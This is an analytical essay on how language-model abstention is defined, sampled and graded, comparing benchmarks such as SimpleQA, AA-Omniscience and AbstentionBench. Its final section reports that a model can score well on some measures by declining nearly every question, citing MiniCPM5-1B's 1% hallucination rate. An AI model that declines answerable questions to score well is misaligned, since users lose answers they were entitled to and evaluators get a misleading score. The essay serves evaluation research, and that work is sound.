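Some of the labels may be wrong. Language models wrote the questions and checked the options against the source papers, and no expert in the field reviewed them. If an option labeled wrong is in fact defensible, a model that picks it would be counted as failing to abstain even though its answer was good.

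The number of Astra's abstentions that count as false also depends on the label. Judging from the published figures, Astra answered 37% of the questions that included a right option and got about nine in ten of those right, while ChatGPT 5.6 Sol answered nearly all of them and got about 58% right. ArcticAbstain counts each of Astra's abstentions on these questions as false. Under Feng and colleagues' label, an abstention would be false only if Astra would otherwise have picked the right option, and the benchmark doesn't include a run in which Astra had to choose an option.

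## Which abstentions were warranted

Whether Astra was wrong to decline so many ArcticAbstain questions depends on what makes an abstention warranted. Of the four definitions in use, one is based on the question, another on what the model knows, a third on one particular answer, and the fourth on the stakes.

### Four definitions and one question

On the simplest definition, an abstention is warranted if the question has no answer. AbstentionBench labels its questions this way, and *Answering the Wrong Question* (Gourabathina, Padhi et al., 2026) lists most of the same kinds of unanswerable question. Testers can assign these labels before running any model, but a model gets no credit for admitting that it doesn't know the answer to an answerable question.

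Under a second definition, an abstention is warranted if the model doesn't know the answer. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) takes this definition from a saying of Confucius and describes an honest model as one that answers what it knows and admits what it doesn't know. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses the same idea.

Under a third definition, an abstention is warranted if the model would have answered wrongly on that attempt. Feng and colleagues use this definition, as do An and Xu (2025) in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* and Gourabathina and colleagues when they calculate abstention accuracy. It requires forcing the model to answer each question only once, and it counts the errors that abstentions spared the user.

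The fourth comes from Chow's rule and the thresholds of Kalai and colleagues. An abstention is warranted if the chance of being right was below the threshold t that the error penalty sets, because declining then had the higher expected score. This holds whether or not a forced answer would have been correct.

One of Yang and colleagues' examples is a trivia question about which conductor was married to one of the subjects of the film *Hilary and Jackie*. The answer is Daniel Barenboim. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, named the actor John Gielgud, and three further attempts shown in the paper name three other wrong people. Suppose a better model names Barenboim in six of ten attempts but declines when a tester asks the question.

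| Definition | Detail | Was the abstention warranted? |
|---|---|---|
| The question has no answer | The answer is Barenboim | No |
| The model does not know | Knowing takes 1 right answer in 10 | No |
| The model does not know | Knowing takes 10 right answers in 10 | Yes |
| It would have answered wrongly | The forced answer is Barenboim | No |
| It would have answered wrongly | The forced answer is someone else | Yes |
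| Its chance was below the threshold | Penalty of 1, threshold of 50% | No |
| Its chance was below the threshold | Penalty of 3, threshold of 75% | Yes |

The model, the question and the abstention are the same in every row. The abstention would be needless under all four definitions if the model were always right, but only under the first if it were always wrong. The other three give different results for questions that the model sometimes gets right.

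A single score can also mix different definitions of a warranted abstention. Gourabathina and colleagues calculate abstention accuracy on nine datasets, three of which include questions with no answer. The five existing methods they tested scored, on average, 14 to 20 percentage points lower on those three than on the other datasets in the same subject areas. Other differences between the datasets may explain part of that gap. Still, a pooled average can hide the fact that a model abstains when it would be wrong but answers questions that have no answer.

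### Sampling answers to find out what a model knows

Nobody can look up what a language model knows, so testers usually ask it the same question several times. If c of k answers are right, the model counts as knowing the answer when

c/k ≥ τ,

where τ is a cut-off that the tester chooses.

Yang and colleagues take ten answers to each question and set τ at 0.1, so one right answer is enough for the question to count as known. Cheng and colleagues also take ten, but by default they require all ten to be right. A question that the model gets right one to nine times out of ten is therefore known under Yang and colleagues' rule but unknown under Cheng and colleagues' default. Both teams used questions from TriviaQA and chat versions of Llama 2.

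Under the strict cut-off, 45% of 11,313 TriviaQA questions and 25% of a set of real Google queries counted as known for the smallest Llama 2 chat model. Cheng and colleagues call a high cut-off conservative and a low one aggressive, so choosing a cut-off is partly a decision about risk. If c/k estimates the chance of being right, τ is equivalent to the threshold t. A cut-off of 0.1 then implies an error penalty of 0.11, and no finite penalty corresponds to a cut-off of 1.

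Cheng and colleagues' main score, the truthful rate, counts both right answers to any question and abstentions on unknown questions as successes. It rose as they raised the cut-off, and they conclude that a high cut-off makes a model more truthful. But part of the rise comes from the change in labels. When a higher cut-off moves a question from known to unknown, an abstention on it changes from a failure to a success, while a right answer still counts as a success. On the Google queries, a program that declined everything would have a truthful rate of 75.4%, higher than the 72.3% reached by their best trained model.

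### How k, the cut-off, temperature and prompt change the label

If each answer is independent and has a chance p of being right, then

P(at least 1 of k is right) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

P(all k are right) = pᵏ.

The table gives the chance, to the nearest percent, that a tester would label a question known.

| Chance of being right each time | At least 1 of 10 | At least 1 of 100 | At least 5 of 10 | All 10 | All 100 |
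|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 94% | 100% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 1% |

More samples make the lenient rule more lenient and the strict rule stricter. The one-in-ten rule would almost always label an answer as known even if the model were guessing blindly among four options, with a 25% chance of being right. An intermediate cut-off gives more consistent labels as the number of samples grows. If a model is right 60% of the time and the cut-off is one half, ten samples give the label "known" 83% of the time and a hundred give it 98%.

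Temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, also matters. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely continuation, while at temperature 1 it picks each continuation with the probability it assigns to it. Suppose a model gives the right one-word answer a probability of 30% and two wrong answers 40% and 30%. At temperature 0 it is wrong every time, so the question counts as unknown under any cut-off. At temperature 1 it has a 97% chance of being right at least once in ten tries.

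Both teams sampled at temperature 1 to create their labels but ran nearly all their tests at temperature 0, so the labels describe the model under different settings from the tests. Cheng and colleagues also sampled only from the most likely word fragments, those making up the top 90% of the probability at each step. If a right answer begins with a discarded fragment, it never appears, however many samples the tester takes.

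Yang and colleagues acknowledge that rephrasing a question can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Their results show that adding an instruction to the prompt can do the same. They had a Llama 2 model write simple questions and kept 1,000 that it answered correctly. When they added an instruction that allowed it to decline, its accuracy fell from 100% to 96.8%. It declined only 1.5% of the questions, so at least 17 right answers became wrong. With the same instruction, the accuracy of another small model, Qwen-Chat-7B, fell from 44% to 1.5% on TriviaQA because it stopped giving valid replies. A tester who sampled answers with that prompt would conclude that the model knew almost nothing.

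The grader affects the label too. Cheng and colleagues checked whether the reference answer appeared in the response, a method that earlier work found to agree with people about 90% of the time on a sample of TriviaQA. When all ten answers have to be right, a question the model knows is labeled unknown if the grader misses even one correct answer.

Some questions are unknown to the model by construction, so labelling them requires no sampling. Cheng and colleagues asked about invented entities, and Yang and colleagues asked who wrote particular scientific papers from 2023, chosen so that the model could not know them. Given only an instruction that it could decline, Cheng and colleagues' model declined 92% of its questions, and Yang and colleagues' model declined 29%. The models and instructions differed, and the paper titles were deliberately confusing. Some unknown questions are harder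 to recognise than others, even when the label is certain.

### Facts that a model holds but rarely states

Sampling can entirely miss something a model knows. *Inside-Out* (2025) compares the facts models encode internally with those they express, and reports an extreme case in which a model perfectly knows an answer but is very unlikely to produce it even once in repeated sampling. In such a case, raising the number of samples, k, would do little to correct the label.

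The 2026 paper *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* suggests that such failures of recall are common in leading models. It reports that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encode 95% to 98% of the facts tested, but fail to recall 26% to 34% of them when they answer directly. The failures drop to 11% or 12% when the models think before answering. Whether a fact counts as known can therefore depend on whether the model thinks first.

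If "knows" means "encodes", almost no abstention on those facts would be warranted, because the models encode nearly all of them. But a user gains nothing from a fact the model can't retrieve. Yang and colleagues therefore judge a model by whether it can answer correctly, which they say is more practical than determining whether it has the knowledge somewhere. That seems right for scoring abstentions, though it makes the label depend on the model's settings as well as the facts it encodes.

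### Prudence and over-conservativeness

Yang and colleagues use the one-in-ten rule to prepare training data, but not to score the result. For that they compare the model's answer before and after they train or prompt it to decline, with one answer each time at temperature 0. They calculate

over-conservativeness = (right before, declined after) / (all right before),

prudence = (not right before, declined after) / (not right before, not right after).

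"Not right" covers both wrong answers and abstentions. The honesty score is the average of prudence and one minus over-conservativeness. A model that never declines and a model that always declines both score 50%.

The table gives TriviaQA results for the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

| Version | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Honesty score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% | 50.0% | 73.7% |
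| Told that it may decline | 33.8% | 12.5% | 60.6% | 64.7% |
| Trained with one known-or-unknown label per question | 47.7% | 9.9% | 68.9% | 71.3% |
| Trained on all ten sampled answers | 67.7% | 15.9% | 75.9% | 68.9% |

The last version has the highest honesty score, and it declined 15.9% of the questions that the original got right. Some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses that a cautious model should withhold, but one earlier answer per question isn't enough to tell which were guesses and which the original knew.

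The comparison also leaves out questions that the original model got wrong and the new version gets right. An and Xu's scores omit them too, because their table has no cell for a correct answer to an "unknown" question, meaning one the model didn't answer correctly before training. On Pararel, a set of questions about relations between things, their method raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 48.8% to 59.4%, so at least a tenth of the questions were "unknown" but answered correctly after training. The model trained on other Pararel questions, so it may have become better at this kind of question rather than just getting lucky.

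An and Xu use another standard in training, rewarding the model for expressing confidence when at least five of ten sampled answers agree, whether or not those answers are right. A model that follows this rule will confidently repeat a consistent mistake, and the score will count that as a failure to abstain.

### A perfect decision-maker, judged by hindsight

Judging an abstention by whether a forced answer would have been correct can make good decisions look bad. Suppose a model's chance of being right, p, is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, and that the model knows p for each question and abstains whenever p is below t. No other policy has a higher expected score.

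A forced answer to a declined question would be wrong with probability 1 − p. Averaging over the declined questions gives

abstention precision = (1/t) ∫₀ᵗ (1 − p) dp = 1 − t/2.

| Penalty | Threshold | Declined, per 100 | Would have been wrong | Would have been right | Abstention precision | Abstention accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 75% | 75 | 46.9 | 28.1 | 62.5% | 69% |
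| 9 | 90% | 90 | 49.5 | 40.5 | 55% | 59% |

At a threshold of 90%, 45% of the abstentions withhold an answer that would have been right. This makes the model's abstentions look poorly chosen, although every decision it made was the best available. They look worse as the stakes rise, because high stakes require the model to decline questions it would probably get right.

Abstention accuracy has a built-in penalty for wrong answers. It uses hindsight to decide which abstentions count, so a question the model would get right with probability p scores p on average if answered and 1 − p if declined. Declining therefore scores higher only when p is below 50%. That threshold is right when a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one gains (a penalty of 1), but the metric applies it whatever the real stakes are. If the real penalty is 9 and p is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions,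 a model that declines only below 50% gets the best possible abstention accuracy but scores −75 points per hundred questions, while one that declines below 90% scores 5.

The even spread of p is an assumption. For any spread, hindsight precision equals one minus the average p of the declined questions. A perfect decision-maker declines only when p is below t, so its precision should exceed 1 − t, apart from chance variation on a small test. A lower figure shows that some abstentions were needless. This check is weak at high stakes, where t = 90%, because precision would have to fall below 10% to reveal a problem. High precision is also weak evidence of good abstention if the test is too hard for the model.

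Testers can use hindsight to compare two methods that withhold the same number of answers from the same set. The method that withholds more wrong answers is better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Luck affects individual answers, but it averages out over a large test and doesn't favour either method. Hindsight becomes unreliable when testers use it to compare models with different thresholds.

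### How many of GPT-5-mini's abstentions were needless

GPT-5-mini's SimpleQA runs with and without an instruction to guess allow a rough estimate for a real model. With the instruction, the model answered about 62 more questions per hundred and got about 6 more right, a net gain equal to roughly 9% of the abstentions it gave up.

The figure is net because the model may also have changed its other answers. If it lost two right answers per hundred questions from the first run, it must have got about 8 of the formerly declined questions right, or 13% of them. The totals alone allow any share from zero to 35%, but the high end would require GPT-5-mini to lose every right answer it gave in the first run, which is very unlikely. The older model o4-mini provides a partial check. It declined few questions in either run, and its right answers changed by only 0.4 per hundred, though a stable total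 can also result from gains and losses that cancel out.

Even if exactly 9.4% of the forced answers to declined questions were right, that figure wouldn't identify which abstentions were needless. It could come from a model with a 9.4% chance of answering each declined question correctly, or from one that always gets the same 9.4% of them right and the rest wrong.

| Share of the declined questions | Same small chance on each | Always right on a few |
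|---|---|---|
| Right in one forced run | 9% | 9% |
| Known, if 1 right answer in 10 is enough | 63% | 9% |
| Known, if all 10 must be right | 0% | 9% |
| Needlessly declined at a penalty of 1 | 0% | 9% |

The total limits how many abstentions could have been needless. If the declined questions had an average chance of 9.4% of being answered correctly, the share with a chance of at least t can't be more than 9.4%/t, since a larger share would push the average above 9.4%. At a penalty of 1, where t is 50%, no more than 19% of the abstentions could have been needless. At a penalty of 9, the limit is about 10%. GPT-5-mini's abstentions on SimpleQA were therefore mostly warranted if a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains. By the first definition, almost none were, because SimpleQA's questions are supposed to have answers.

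### Evidence that would settle the question

Only the threshold definition evaluates the decision itself, based on the expected gain or loss when the model made it. To apply it, a tester would fix the error penalty in advance, let the model answer or decline, and then force it to answer each declined question many times to estimate its chance of being right. An abstention was needless if that chance was above the threshold. If the penalty weren't fixed in advance, the tester could choose one afterwards that made the abstentions look good or bad.

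*I-CALM* pairs each abstention with a forced guess, but a single guess has the hindsight problem. Ten forced answers per question would settle the clear cases. A model with a 50% chance of being right gets one or none right out of ten only about 1% of the time, so that result is good evidence of a lower chance. Distinguishing an 80% chance from a 90% one takes about a hundred answers. The forced answers should use the same temperature and amount of thinking as the original run, because both can change how often the model is right.

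Asking a question repeatedly doesn't fully remove hindsight. A model that names the same conductor in all ten answers will be right every time or never, and it may have no way of telling which. The tester therefore has to estimate its chance of being right from similar questions. The tester could group questions by how often the model's answers agree and calculate how often the most common answer is right in each group. Suppose that answer is right for 70% of the questions where nine out of ten answers agree. If the model should answer only when its chance of being right is at least 75%, abstaining on those questions was warranted, even where the most common answer was right.

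## Recognising abstentions and hedges in free text

A tester has to establish that a model abstained before asking whether the abstention was warranted. This takes no judgement on a multiple-choice test with an "I abstain" option. In free text, a response may contain "I don't know" followed by a guess, a correct answer with an expression of doubt, or nothing. A person or a program has to label each response right, wrong or declined before anyone can calculate coverage, selective accuracy, a penalty score or abstention recall.

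A comparison between two models can depend on whether abstentions are recognised. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of what models know about particular entities, sorts responses into those that match a reference description, those that are hallucinated and those that abstain. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both matched the reference 38.8% of the time, but Llama hallucinated in 30.0% of its responses and Gemma in 58.7%. Llama abstained in the remaining 31% and Gemma in under 3%. If the benchmark had counted Llama's abstentions as hallucinations, the two models would have looked almost identical.

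### Three sets of rules for the same response

The grader prompt that Wei and colleagues wrote for SimpleQA uses a question about the names of Barack Obama's children as an example. A response that gives both names counts as correct even if it expresses uncertainty, while one that suggests a child may be named James counts as incorrect even with several caveats. Responses that lack the full reference answer but don't contradict it count as "not attempted".

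As a result, small differences between responses can change the grade. When the question asks for the names of Obama's children, a response that admits to not knowing them but says he has three children is graded "incorrect", while one that declines to name them and says he has two is graded "not attempted". "Malia" alone is incorrect, but a response that names Malia and expresses doubt about the other child is not attempted. If the correct answer is 120k, "100k" is incorrect and "around 100k" is not attempted.

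AA-Omniscience adds a fourth class for partly correct answers and gives more weight to an admission of ignorance. In one example from the prompt by Jackson and colleagues, the question is who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy, and the reference answer is Carl Ginet. A response that admits not knowing, but says it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, counts as not attempted. It would probably be incorrect under SimpleQA's rules, which reject a hedged list that includes a wrong answer. With an error penalty of 1, the response would then lose a point under SimpleQA's rules but not under AA-Omniscience's.

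The boundary of the partly correct class is also unclear. According to the prompt, "100.2 million" is correct when the reference answer is 100 million, but "28.1 million" is only partly correct when the reference is 28, because the answer gives more detail than the question requires.

AbstentionBench's grader only classifies each response as an abstention or not. Kirichenko and colleagues define abstention to include correcting a false premise (replying "Leopards don't have wings" when asked whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds), giving an approximate answer with a disclaimer about out-of-date knowledge, and answering each possible reading of an ambiguous question. This definition suits a benchmark about flawed questions, but on a factual test it would count many cautious correct answers as abstentions.

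| Response | SimpleQA | AA-Omniscience | AbstentionBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, then "but I'm not sure" | Correct | No explicit rule | Abstention if it expresses enough doubt |
| "I don't know, but it could be X or Y", where X is right | Incorrect | Not attempted | Abstention |
| Accurate but too coarse a number | Not attempted if it says "around" | Partly correct | Not an abstention without a caveat |
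| Only a clarifying question | Not attempted | Not attempted | Abstention |
| Empty response | Not attempted, by definition | Not attempted | No explicit rule |
| Refusal on safety grounds | Not attempted, by definition | Not attempted | Safety questions left out |

The last two rows cover missing answers that don't reflect a judgement about what the model can answer correctly. A model that reasons at length may reach its output limit before it answers, which leaves the user without an answer even though the model didn't abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues tried to prevent this by stopping the reasoning after 4,000 tokens (word fragments) and adding text that prompted a final answer, though a DeepSeek model sometimes kept reasoning. Similarly, a model that refuses a medical question for safety reasons may be able to answer it correctly. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* deliberately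 groups safety refusals with ambiguous questions and missing knowledge, which makes sense for studying how models refuse but not for measuring whether they can detect their own errors.

### Phrase lists, classifiers and language-model graders

The simplest detector searches for a fixed string. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) defines a correct abstention as an output that begins with the word "ABSTAIN". This rule is easy to check, but it works only for models that follow the format and would miss a plain "I can't tell".

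A looser detector labels a response as declined if it contains any phrase from a list, such as "I don't know" or "cannot determine". This takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it makes predictable mistakes. It labels "I don't know why people say Sydney, because the capital is Canberra" as declined, although the response answers the question. It also misses abstentions such as "No reliable source gives a figure", which contains no listed phrase.

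A trained classifier can learn from wording that nobody thought to list. People label a large sample of responses, a small model learns to predict the labels from the text, and the tester checks it on responses it hasn't seen. A related method converts each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how close that list is to the lists for some standard refusals. Kirichenko and colleagues found that several earlier tests used this method, but decided it couldn't cover the many forms an abstention can take. The leopard response, for example, has little in common with "I don't know".

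Most recent benchmarks instead use a language model as the grader. The tester gives it the category definitions, some examples, the question, the reference answer and the response, and it returns the name or letter of a category. AbstentionBench's grader also receives a label indicating whether the model should have abstained. The prompt includes a warning that this label may be wrong, but a grader that still relied on it in doubtful cases would overstate the tested model's performance, because it would record abstentions on unanswerable questions and answers on the rest.

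To make such graders more reliable, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) adds an "unknown" class to SimpleQA's three, for when the grader can't determine whether the response matches the reference. It also averages three grades from Gemini 2.5 Pro for each response, which reduces random variation but not mistakes the grader makes every time. Its "hedging rate" is the share of questions not attempted, a confusing name because SimpleQA's rules count most hedged answers as correct or incorrect.

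Jackson and colleagues instruct the tested model to give only the answer and to be clear if it doesn't know. This probably prevents many borderline responses, but the results describe how the model behaves under that instruction rather than in an ordinary conversation.

### How often graders are wrong

Wei and colleagues did not formally study their grader, but they read 100 responses from each of its three classes and disagreed with it on two of the 300. The grader did worse in another check in the same paper. A person answered 1,000 of the questions, and the grader marked 56 of the answers incorrect. Fifteen of those turned out to be correct, which is 1.5% of all the answers but more than a quarter of the "incorrect" grades.

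In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) looked for responses that were hard to grade by running the SimpleQA grader ten times on each response, with a high level of randomness, and reading those whose grades varied most. Some were soft refusals, and others claimed that the information didn't exist or was hard to find. One question was how many years a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in his department. The reference answer is seven, but the response said that the show never gives an exact number and that he had been there for a very long time.

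Approximate numbers also caused disagreement, so Haas and colleagues added an acceptable range to each numeric reference answer. That change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions.

The *Severance* response is hard to classify because it declines to give a number but also makes a false claim about the show. *KoSimpleQA* (Ko, Chae and colleagues, 2025), a test of Korean cultural knowledge, counts such responses as incorrect. It counts a response as "not attempted" only if the model refuses explicitly or admits ignorance, which rules out vague responses. The aim is to stop models from getting credit for invalid refusals. A user wrongly told that no answer exists may well stop looking for one.

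For AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because it agreed with human grading better than three other models, including GPT-5. They don't report how often it agreed. Their scores varied very little over ten repeated runs, but a grader that makes the same mistakes every time would also produce stable scores.

Kirichenko and colleagues, who created AbstentionBench, report 88% agreement for its grader, Llama 3.1 8B, but Pan and colleagues attribute a figure of 82.3% to them. Kirichenko and colleagues labelled 300 responses from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B by hand, used half to develop the grader and tested three candidate graders on the other half.

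| Grader | Agreement with people | Share of real abstentions found | Share of its "abstention" labels that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 83% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 75% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 77% | 96% |

With about 150 test responses, the margin of error on the 88% is roughly five percentage points. The graders' overall figures are nearly equal, but they make different mistakes. The table implies that Llama 3.1 8B wrongly labels about 9% of answers as abstentions, and GPT-4o about 2%. If a model declined 70 of 100 unanswerable questions, Llama 3.1 8B would count about 61 abstentions and GPT-4o about 55. These error rates can't hold for every type of question, since some models had nearly perfect measured recall on AbstentionBench's unknowable questions.

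Other recent checks also found that graders tend to overcount abstentions. The detector in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) combines key phrases with a language model. It agreed with the majority of human annotators on 84 of 100 responses, but it counted 43 abstentions where they counted 33. Of its 16 errors, 13 were answers that it labelled as abstentions, mostly because it gave too much weight to hedging, including in responses that reasoned at length about missing information but ended with a definite answer.

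*AgentAbstain* (2026) tests models that carry out tasks. Its grader differed from the human majority on only 4 of 200 responses, again by marking abstentions where people did not. The grader first had to be instructed that blocking a problematic step while completing the safe ones also counts as abstaining.

Raw agreement can look high simply because one class is common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

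κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of refusals, people judged 77 of 100 responses non-compliant, and the grader agreed with them 95% of the time. Two raters assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree about 65% of the time, so the grader's kappa is about 0.86. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports kappas of 0.89 and 0.93 between its grader and two human reviewers on whether a response helps, deflects or refuses outright. The reviewers' agreement with each other was 0.88, so on this task the grader agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

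### What five misgraded answers do to a score

Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 40 wrong and declines 10. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, which here is 40/50 = 80%. The table shows what happens when the grader mistakes five hedged answers for abstentions.

| Grading | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Score with L = 1 |
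|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 50 | 40 | 10 | 50% | 80% | 10 |
| Five wrong answers graded as declined | 50 | 35 | 15 | 50% | 70% | 15 |
| Five right answers graded as declined | 45 | 40 | 15 | 45% | 73% | 5 |

The hallucination rate falls in both cases, so a grader that labels too many answers as abstentions always makes a model look better on this measure, even when some of those answers are right. The effect on a penalty score depends on the penalty L, because each wrong answer mislabelled as an abstention adds L points. With a penalty of 9, the five mislabelled errors would add 45 points instead of 5.

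Partly correct answers also lower the published rate, since Jackson and colleagues include them in the denominator but not the numerator:

hallucination rate = wrong / (partly correct + wrong + declined).

If the grader moves five of the model's 50 right answers into the partly correct class, the rate falls from 80% to 40/55 = 73%, even though the number of wrong answers hasn't changed. A strict grader can therefore make a model seem both less knowledgeable and less prone to hallucinate. Leaving partly correct answers out of the calculation would keep the rate at 80%, and counting them as wrong would raise it to 82%.

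### Whether a hedge is an answer

A grader might count hedges as answers because the user receives a name or a number and may act on it, and because a model could add "I think" to everything if that were enough to avoid a penalty. A grader might instead count them as abstentions because a response such as the one about fake barns contains an open admission of ignorance and offers only leads. Grading it like a confident false answer would discourage candid responses.

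A third option treats a hedge as an answer with a probability attached. The tester measures how often answers with a given phrase are right, then compares that rate with the threshold for the chosen penalty. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) provides the figures needed to do this for a Qwen model and a Llama model, using free-text outputs that described each model's knowledge of the question.

| Wording | Qwen: answers | Qwen: right | Llama: answers | Llama: right |
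|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 626 | 79.9% | 1,025 | 70.9% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 120 | 41.7% | 484 | 51.2% |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 99 | 28.3% | 237 | 30.0% |
| No such words | 1,758 | 58.7% | 712 | 61.1% |

Accuracy falls as the stated certainty falls, so the words are informative, but the same word can correspond to different accuracy in different models. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, an answer is worth giving if its chance of being right is above 50%. Llama's "likely" answers are just above that threshold, and Qwen's are not. Any conversion from words to probabilities has to be specific to the model, and probably to the type of question too.

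Qwen also used no such words in two thirds of its answers. About 86% of its wrong answers contained no expression of doubt, compared with 59% of Llama's, so even a perfect rule for detecting hedges would miss most errors.

The next table applies three treatments to these figures. The net score is right answers minus wrong ones, per hundred answers.

| Treatment | Qwen: accuracy | Llama: accuracy | Qwen: net score | Llama: net score |
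|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hedges count as answers | 61.9% | 60.2% | 23.7 | 20.5 |
| "Not sure" and "possibly" count as abstentions | 60.8% | 57.3% | 25.4 | 24.3 |
| "I believe" and "likely" count as abstentions too | 58.9% | 47.3% | 26.1 | 23.9 |

Qwen leads throughout, but its lead in accuracy grows from under 2 points to more than 11 because Llama hedges far more often. The gap in net score is smallest under the middle treatment. Publishing only one row would mislead readers about how far apart the models are.

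People also disagree about what a hedge is. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), two raters sorted responses into hedged ("I think"), qualified ("likely") and assertive ("definitely"). Their kappa was initially 0.50, compared with 0.85 for whether the answer was correct. After rereading the definitions and scoring the responses again, they agreed completely, so clear definitions can greatly improve agreement.

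The definition of hedging also has to suit the task. *Jagged Judges* (2026) has a grader rate hedging from 1 to 5, which avoids forcing every response into two classes. The scale counts opposing arguments and caveats as hedging, which works for essays that defend a position. On a factual test, however, a note that a population figure comes from the 2020 census would raise the rating without casting doubt on the answer.

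Another approach scores expressions of doubt separately from correctness. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, assesses chatbots on five criteria, including factual accuracy and transparency, which covers communicating uncertainty. A hedged error still counts as an error, but the model gets credit for the warning.

### What readers do with a hedge

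Whether a hedge works more like an answer or an abstention depends partly on the reader. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) examined how often people accepted an AI partner's contributions with and without hedges. When the system hedged based on its own uncertainty, 29 of the 42 hedged turns were wrong and 13 were right. Acceptance of wrong turns was 41% with hedging and 57% without. Acceptance of right turns was 49% with hedging and 87% without.

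With so few turns, the differences between the two conditions were not statistically significant. Still, people accepted a good share of the hedged errors, which an abstention would have prevented, and rejected about half of the hedged correct answers, most of which they would have accepted without the hedge. If that pattern holds more widely, counting a hedge as a full answer overstates both its value and its harm, while counting it as an abstention ignores both.

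### What to publish with the scores

A score is much easier to interpret if the tester publishes the full grader prompt and the exact version of the grading model. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* reuses AbstentionBench's prompt with a different grader, gpt-oss-120b, and acknowledges that its results may reflect biases specific to that grader. The 88% agreement measured for Llama 3.1 8B doesn't apply to gpt-oss-120b.

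Testers should break down the grader's agreement with human labels by class, showing how many wrong answers the grader labelled as abstentions and how many abstentions it labelled as wrong answers. The sample should include responses from every model in the comparison, because a grader that classifies one model's terse refusals correctly may misclassify another's long caveats. If a tester reads 100 responses from a class and finds no mistakes, the true error rate in that class could be as high as 3%.

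Finally, the tester can publish scores under both treatments of hedges. Suppose that 4 of the 50 right answers and 5 of the 40 wrong ones in the earlier example were hedged. Counting hedges as answers gives an accuracy of 50%, a hallucination rate of 80% and a score of 10 with L = 1. Counting them as abstentions gives 46%, 65% and 11. The score rises by only 1 point, but the hallucination rate falls by 15, so a ranking based on that rate should show it under both treatments. The tester should also count empty responses and safety refusals separately, so that readers can decide whether to include them among the abstentions.

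## How declining too much can raise a score

A model can raise some scores by declining more often, even if the grader labels every response correctly. A quick way to find these scores is to calculate each one for Model C, the imaginary model that declines all 100 questions.

| Score | Model C's result | How good that is |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0% | Worst possible |
| SimpleQA's F-score | 0% | Worst possible |
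| Selective accuracy | None | Cannot be ranked |
| Right minus wrong answers (L = 1) | 0 | Better than any model with more wrong answers than right ones |
| 0.75 points per abstention, none per error | 75 | Better than any model with selective accuracy below 75% |
| Hallucination rate | 0% | Best possible |
| Abstention recall | 100% | Best possible |
| Abstention F1, half the questions unanswerable | 67% | Better than all eight models tested on ArcticAbstain |
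| Honesty score of Yang and colleagues | 50% | Same as a model that never declines |

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model can raise its score on their Omniscience Index, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, by declining too often. Only three of the 36 models they first tested scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and placed fourth. They consider such extreme caution rare in practice. The most cautious of the 36 models attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%.

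A test made up entirely of questions that a model should decline can't detect whether the model declines too much. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* includes such a test, with 100 questions from TruthfulQA that lack supporting evidence. The score is the share of questions declined, so Model C would score 100%. The paper's main test also has answerable questions, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini needlessly declined 10% of those when instructed to abstain without evidence.

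### The model with the lowest hallucination rate

In September 2026, the results page for Jackson and colleagues' benchmark listed MiniCPM5-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, with the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. The next lowest was 12%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) reports that the model declined the vast majority of the questions and had an index score of −1.

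If both figures come from the same run, the model got less than 1% of the questions right. A hallucination rate that rounds to 1% means fewer than 1.5 wrong answers per hundred questions, and an index that rounds to −1 means at least 0.5 more wrong answers than right ones per hundred. Leaving aside partly correct answers, the model answered at most 2.5% of the questions, and at most 40% of those answers were right. A program that always replied "I don't know" would have beaten it on both the index and the hallucination rate.

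Artificial Analysis calls declining the more honest posture, and there is a good case for that. Other models with under 2 billion parameters scored between −70 and −89 on the index, so none of them got more than about 15% of the questions right. If MiniCPM5-1B knows as little as they do, most of its abstentions spared the user a wrong answer.

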